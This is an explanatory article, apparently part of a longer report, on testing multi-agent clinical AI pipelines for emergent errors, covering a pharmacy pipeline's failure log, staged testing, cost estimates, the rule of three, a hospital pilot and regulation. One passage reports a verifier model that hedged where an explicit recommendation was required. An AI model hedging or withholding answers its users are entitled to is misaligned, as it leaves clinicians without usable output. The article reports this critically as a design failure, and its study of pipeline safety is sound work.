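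Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. Teams with an orchestrator lost track of earlier information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline, and contradicted themselves at a rate of 9.1%, compared with 12.3% to 18.7%. They also had coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what, at a rate of 1.8%, and teams that combined an orchestrator with debate had them at a rate of 12.4%. A single agent cannot have such failures, because it has no other agents to coordinate with. Not all of these failures are emergent errors, since a conflict over a task may waste time without producing a false claim.

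Sorting errors by type can also hide emergent ones. Pipeline A gave 30 wrong doses and the single agent gave 60, but all 30 could be in patients for whom every agent gets the dose right when working alone. As with the Stanford team's wrong diagnoses, only a case-by-case comparison would show how many are emergent.

A rise in average accuracy can hide new errors. In the stroke study, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy in choosing a treatment rose from 72.4% to 82.5% with the chain. This net gain of about 10 patients in every 100 could mean that the chain corrected the choice for 10 and spoiled it for none, or that it corrected 25 and spoiled 15. Yan and colleagues tested the difference with McNemar's test, which uses these two counts, the cases that only the chain got right and the cases that only the single model got right.

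## How testing a pipeline differs from testing its models

Before a hospital uses a pipeline, it needs to know which false claims that pipeline makes. It cannot learn this from comparisons of other systems, or from good scores for the separate models alone. A model test usually consists of fixed questions with known answers, but most agents in a pipeline receive text that another agent has just written, and they must produce answers that the next agent can use.

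### Inputs, outputs and variation

Suppose the developers test the merging agent from the case of the woman with atrial fibrillation and an arthritic knee. They use 100 sets of specialist reports written by doctors, who date their results and mention drugs that might conflict. The specialist agents may do neither, so a good score on the doctors' reports is weak evidence of how the merging agent will handle the agents' reports. The developers have to test it on reports the specialist agents write, without filling in missing information.

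Developers also need several versions of each report. An imaging agent may write "possible embolism" in nine runs out of ten and "embolism" in the tenth. If developers save one report and reuse it in every test, they will probably never see what the merging agent does when it receives "embolism" instead.

An agent's output can also be sound and still damage the next stage. *MDIA* lists several changes that failed to improve a seven-stage diagnostic pipeline. In one, the developers inserted a safety reviewer after the intake stage, and its output replaced the case file that later stages needed. In another, they upgraded the verifier to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hedged where the scoring rules required an explicit recommendation. The developers also found that one of their test routes ran only the intake agent, so its results were correct for that agent but did not show how the full pipeline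 behaved.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, highlights the point where an agent's decision becomes a command to other software. A reasonable decision can cause harm there if the command contains a wrong parameter. For example, a dosing agent might correctly choose 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day but enter "2.5 mg" in a field for the total daily dose. The patient would get half the intended dose.

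A pipeline can fail even when every step succeeds. In *Agent Mesh* (2026), which examines how agents delegate tasks, the most common failure was a series of successful actions that no longer changed the outcome. One such loop ran for 54 calls, each of which would have passed a test on its own, and ended only because a person noticed it.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of clinical agents, argues that a system's resilience depends on how its agents are connected, not on how accurate each one is. It cites research in which errors spread most easily when all agents shared one pool of information, while decentralised layouts absorbed local errors. The review probably understates the role of accuracy, since more accurate agents make fewer errors that can spread. But the same agents could be safe in one layout and unsafe in another, and testing the agents alone would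 not show the difference.

### Failures in a pharmacy pipeline

Such failures occurred in PharmMesh, a six-agent pipeline that drafts care plans for pharmacists to review. Its developer kept a log with 31 entries from February and March 2026 and closed 21, mostly by adding a fixed rule in ordinary code. The developer never deletes an entry, and reruns the pipeline on the same four invented patients after major changes.

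One of the four is an 86-year-old who takes the blood thinner warfarin and has neurological symptoms and a history of falls, so a bleed in the brain is an obvious possibility. The reasoning agent listed it as a possible diagnosis in some runs but not in others, so a single run could have made the agent look safe.

The developer turned this failure into a permanent test. If the record shows a blood thinner, neurological symptoms and a risk of falls, the final document must contain "intracranial", "ICH", "subdural" or "hemorrhage", or the run fails. Every run since has passed. The test takes almost no computation and always gives the same result on the same text, but it checks only for words, so a plan that warned about hemorrhage in the stomach would pass without mentioning the brain.

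Another permanent test has a similar weakness. It requires the document to contain a phrase such as "drug interaction" when a patient takes two or more drugs, so a document with the false assurance "No significant drug interactions" would pass. The developer added this test after accidentally deleting an earlier check for one dangerous drug pair while reorganising the code. That accident is a good reason to retest even after changes that don't involve a model.

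In another run with the 86-year-old, the reasoning agent left one of ten drugs out of the care plan. The omission led to a round of revisions through four later agents, and the run took 41.2 minutes instead of the usual 11 to 13. Running the reasoning agent alone could have exposed the missing drug but not its effect on the rest of the pipeline. Now a program lists all active drugs before the reasoning agent starts and instructs it to address each one. According to the log, the agent has since covered every drug on its first attempt. This fix changes the agent's input, and the test is the rerun that checks whether any drug is missing.

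The closest thing to an emergent error in the log concerns an 82-year-old man with digoxin poisoning. The reasoning agent recognised the poisoning and wrote a suitable plan. A reviewing agent then checked the plan for faults, and a later step converted its verdict into an urgency colour. In 6 of 16 runs, the reviewer agreed with the plan. That verdict alone would have marked the patient green, the lowest urgency, because the later step treated a judgment about the plan as a judgment about the patient. The developer added a rule that forces the colour to red when the record shows both a toxic drug level and symptoms of poisoning.

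Better reasoning could make this problem worse. The reasoning agent's plan for the 86-year-old improved so much that the reviewer had no objections, and a high-risk patient with very old test results was rated green. A developer who tested only the reasoning agent would have recorded an improvement.

A correct component may have no effect if nothing uses its output. After a model gave a patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in another, the developer wrote a program to calculate the age from the date of birth. The program worked, but at first no agent received its result.

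The log is more useful as a collection of failures than as evidence that the pipeline is now safe. It covers four invented patients and comes from the pipeline's own developer. One table lists the final safety checks as covering all 81 runs, but another shows them covering only 25 of the 42 runs in the main validation periods. The invented records also lack the field that would show whether a drug is current or historical, so the developer could not test how the pipeline handles old prescriptions. Sharma's safety instructions helped on vignettes but backfired on real records, which is another reason to be cautious.

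### From simulation to deployment

Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute in Australia, argue that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". An agent's behaviour depends on the messages and events it has already encountered, so the same agent may act differently after several rounds than at the start. There are too many possible histories for developers to write a test prompt for each. The green label for a poisoned patient is an example of how safe agents can form an unsafe system, but the argument does not establish how often this happens.

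They recommend testing in four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences:

1. Simulation: the agents work on simplified scenarios, such as invented patients whose specialists disagree.
2. Sandbox: the agents work under realistic conditions but in isolation, for example on stored records in a copy of the hospital's software.
3. Pilot: a few wards use the pipeline, with extra safeguards and close supervision.
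4. Full deployment with monitoring: staff watch for known failures and have a way to report new ones.

If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the developers should find out why before they continue. A successful pilot can also be misleading, because doctors who check every output may fix problems that will reach patients when there is less supervision.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. A simulated rate of 1% and a factor of 3 would give an expected rate of 3%. The developers choose the factor by judging how far they trust the simulation. If the simulation produces no failures, multiplying the rate has no effect, so the developers should instead multiply the highest failure rate consistent with the results.

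Ordinary runs are an inefficient way to look for rare failures. Reid and colleagues recommend provoking them, for instance by withholding important information or adding a malfunctioning agent. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the developers could remove the kidney results and see whether the merging agent asks for them or assumes her kidneys are healthy. Such tests can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will occur in normal use.

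### A protocol for five agents

Suppose her pipeline has a fifth agent, which turns the merging agent's care plan into a discharge letter. A hospital could test the pipeline in six steps.

| Step | What the hospital does | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Solo runs | Runs each agent alone on the full record, several times | Errors the agents make anyway |
| Pairs | Tests all 10 pairs of agents | Conflicting advice and details lost between two agents |
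| End-to-end runs | Runs the whole pipeline on at least 300 patients' records | Errors that involve three or more agents |
| Tracing | Links each claim in the letter to the record or an agent's output | Claims with no source |
| Clinician review | Has doctors judge the untraced claims and a sample of whole letters | False or dangerous advice |
| Rerun | Repeats the relevant tests after any change | Errors that the change introduced |

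Five agents form 10 pairs, but only four exchange text directly. The three specialist agents each send a report to the merging agent, which sends its plan to the letter-writing agent. For each of these four pairs, the hospital gives the first agent's real output to the second and checks what changes.

The specialist agents form another three pairs. They never communicate, so the hospital compares their recommendations, which would reveal the combination of apixaban and naproxen. The last three pairs each match a specialist with the letter-writing agent. Comparing each specialist's report with the finished letter shows whether a "possible" or a date is still there after two handoffs.

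Testing agents in pairs misses errors that arise only when three agents' recommendations are combined. Suppose the cardiology agent recommends a blood pressure drug called an ACE inhibitor, the kidney agent recommends a diuretic and the knee agent recommends naproxen. A reviewer might accept any two of these drugs with some monitoring, but all three together are harder on the kidneys than any pair. Five agents form ten pairs, ten groups of three, five groups of four and one group of five. Testing each of these 26 groups would be tedious, and end-to-end runs are usually a better use of the money.

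Tracing a claim takes more than finding the same words in a source, since the woman's outdated filtration rate and the advice to take naproxen both have a source. A claim that traces only to an agent's output needs a second check against the record, and drug combinations need a separate check. A program can compare every pair of drugs in all 300 letters with a reference list, leaving the doctors more time for claims that no program can judge.

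*ClinLens* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of clinical data, found 111 submissions with a correct final answer but an invalid method. In a stage-by-stage check of 1,010 outputs, 899 used the right patients, but only 59 also used the right episodes of care. The check recorded only the first failure in each output, so it could have missed later mistakes. The hospital should likewise trace every claim in the letter instead of stopping at the first bad one.

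### What the protocol would cost

The solo runs are potentially the most expensive part. At 29 runs per agent, the number needed to be fairly sure of catching a false claim that appears one time in ten, five agents and 300 patients would require

5 × 300 × 29 = 43,500 calls to the models,

compared with 1,500 calls to run the whole pipeline once on each patient.

The hospital can avoid most of this by doing the end-to-end runs first. Suppose the doctors find false claims in 30 of the 300 letters. To find out which claims are emergent, the hospital needs the 29 solo runs only for those 30 patients, which takes 4,350 calls. It should still do one solo run per agent on every patient, another 1,500 calls, because it also needs to know how well one agent would have done without the others. The total, including the end-to-end runs, is 7,350 calls.

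Doctors' time is harder to save. If each of the 300 letters contains 20 claims and 10% of the claims have no source, there are 600 claims to judge. At two minutes per claim, one doctor needs 20 hours, and two doctors working independently need 40 hours in total. Reading every letter in full, at ten minutes each, would take each doctor 50 hours. A hospital could use a model grader to select claims for review, but the grader might make the kind of mistake that Rodrigues found, so the doctors should also read some letters that it passed.

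Doctors who read only the untraced claims would also miss false claims that have a source. A hospital that cannot review every letter in full should at least review those for patients with many drugs or several specialists, because their plans have the most opportunities for conflict.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the doctors read all 300 letters and find no dangerous advice. If the pipeline fails with probability p on each patient, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

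(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 runs, the limit is about 1%, so a hospital that sends 10,000 such letters a year could still expect up to about 100 dangerous ones. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 runs without a dangerous letter.

The limit applies only if the reviewers catch every failure. If they catch half, 300 clean runs allow a true rate of about 2%.

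The limit also depends on whether the runs are independent. Ten runs on each of 30 patients would make 300 runs, but some failures depend mostly on the patient, and for those the hospital has only 30 independent tests. The limit then rises to about 9.5%. With four patients, as in the PharmMesh tests, the pipeline could still fail on as many as 53% of patients, however many times the developer ran it on each one. Repeated runs help find intermittent failures, such as the missing brain bleed, but new patients are more useful for estimating how often the pipeline will fail in practice. With a fixed budget, a sensible compromise is to run the pipeline once on most patients and many times on a smaller, difficult group.

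### After a change of model

If the hospital replaces the cardiology agent's model, the merging agent gets different reports and the letter-writing agent gets different plans, so both can behave differently even though nobody has changed them. Reid and colleagues likewise consider an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool to be effectively a different agent. They also recommend rechecking model graders against human judgments whenever the task, layout or underlying models change.

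When the cardiology agent changes, the hospital can rerun only the cardiology, merging and letter-writing agents. It can reuse the saved reports from the knee and kidney agents, which receive nothing from the cardiology agent. This takes 900 calls for 300 patients instead of 1,500. If only the letter-writing model changes, the hospital can reuse the saved care plans and make just 300 calls. In a pipeline with feedback loops, a change to the last agent can affect the first, so every agent has to run again.

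Choosing the models in the first place is a much bigger task. With three candidates for each of the five roles, there are

3⁵ = 243 possible pipelines.

Testing each of the 243 combinations on 300 patients would take 72,900 end-to-end runs. Testing the candidates one at a time would take only 15 sets of solo runs, but the Stanford team chose its components in a similar way, and the resulting pipeline did worse than most of the others.

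Software testers often compromise by testing only enough combinations to include every pair of choices at least once. For five roles and three candidates, 11 well-chosen pipelines are enough, which means 3,300 runs on the same 300 patients. If the knee agent's candidate A works badly with the merging agent's candidate B, at least one of the 11 will contain both. The method can miss a problem that occurs only with a particular combination of three models, and a bad result will not show which pair caused it. It is probably best for eliminating poor combinations before fully testing the two or three that remain.

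A rerun of 300 patients will reveal a large decline but not a small one. If a change doubled the rate of dangerous letters from 1% to 2%, the hospital would need about 2,300 patients per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the old and new letters for the same patient may reveal a missing drug or a stronger claim long before the difference in failure rates is statistically significant.

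### What a hospital pilot adds

Few clinical pipelines have reached the later stages of testing. In a short review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) finds that most evidence still comes from technical validation, prototypes and conceptual work, with little evaluation in routine care. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) believe they were the first to use real primary care records from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to evaluate a medication safety system based on a language model.

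Stanford's MedAgentBrief is one of the exceptions. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, 11 doctors used it for ten weeks on a hospital ward. Every night, it drafted a summary of each patient's stay, revised the draft using the notes in chronological order, cross-checked it and added citations. The doctors received the summaries by email and could decide whether to use them.

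The system produced 1,274 summaries and covered 384 discharges. Doctors used its text in 57% of cases and gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They rated 88% of these as having no potential for harm, and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that the instruction behind that rating posed no risk.

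These results are encouraging, particularly because the doctors were treating the patients and could recognise missing information. But the 100 summaries are 8% of the total, and doctors may have been more likely to comment on some kinds of summary than others. Even if the 100 were a random sample with no dangerous summaries, the rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three, or about 38 of the 1,274. The 95% interval for the hallucination rate is about 0.2% to 7%.

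According to the press report, every step of the MedAgentBrief workflow ran on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The workflow had no panel of specialists whose advice could conflict. The pilot also did not include solo runs, so nobody can tell which errors came from the sequence of steps. The summaries sometimes failed to convey diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses. These omissions resemble a handoff problem, but one model summarising a long record in a single step could lose the same information.

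The doctors reviewed each summary before using it, which is appropriate in a pilot but doesn't show how safe the system would be if they stopped reading carefully. The hospital could keep measuring this by having someone review a random sample of summaries every month. That would also estimate the error rate better than voluntary feedback does.

### What regulators require

Rules for medical software generally require tests of the complete product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on device software recommends that manufacturers document tests of the whole system as well as its parts. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a device to be safe in combination with any other devices its manufacturer intends it to work with. In England, the NHS standard DCB0160 requires health organisations to manage the clinical risks of the IT systems they introduce.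 These rules are general, so developers still have to decide how many test runs to do and how to look for emergent errors.

EU law is less clear when a clinic connects several products itself. *The Pipeline Gap*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that the law has no category for such a pipeline. The AI Act regulates individual systems, the Product Liability Directive requires an identifiable defective product, and the Medical Device Regulation covers only products with a medical purpose. Most scheduling, coding and billing tools are therefore exempt from the strictest duties, even if an error in one could affect a patient through the others.

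This argument is strongest for administrative tools. According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of Healthcare AI Providers in the EU*, AI that hospitals use in patient care typically counts as both a medical device and a high-risk AI system. A company that sold the five-agent pipeline as one product would probably have to show that the whole product was safe.

The EU rules are also still changing. *The Pipeline Gap* reports that the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Hogan Lovells' *EU liability landscape shifts as AI-enabled devices face diverging MDR, PLD rules* describes a European Commission proposal to exclude medical devices from the AI Act, which would leave more of their regulation to the device rules. In the meantime, a hospital that connects tools from several companies may find that nobody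 has tested them together, even though each company has tested its own product.
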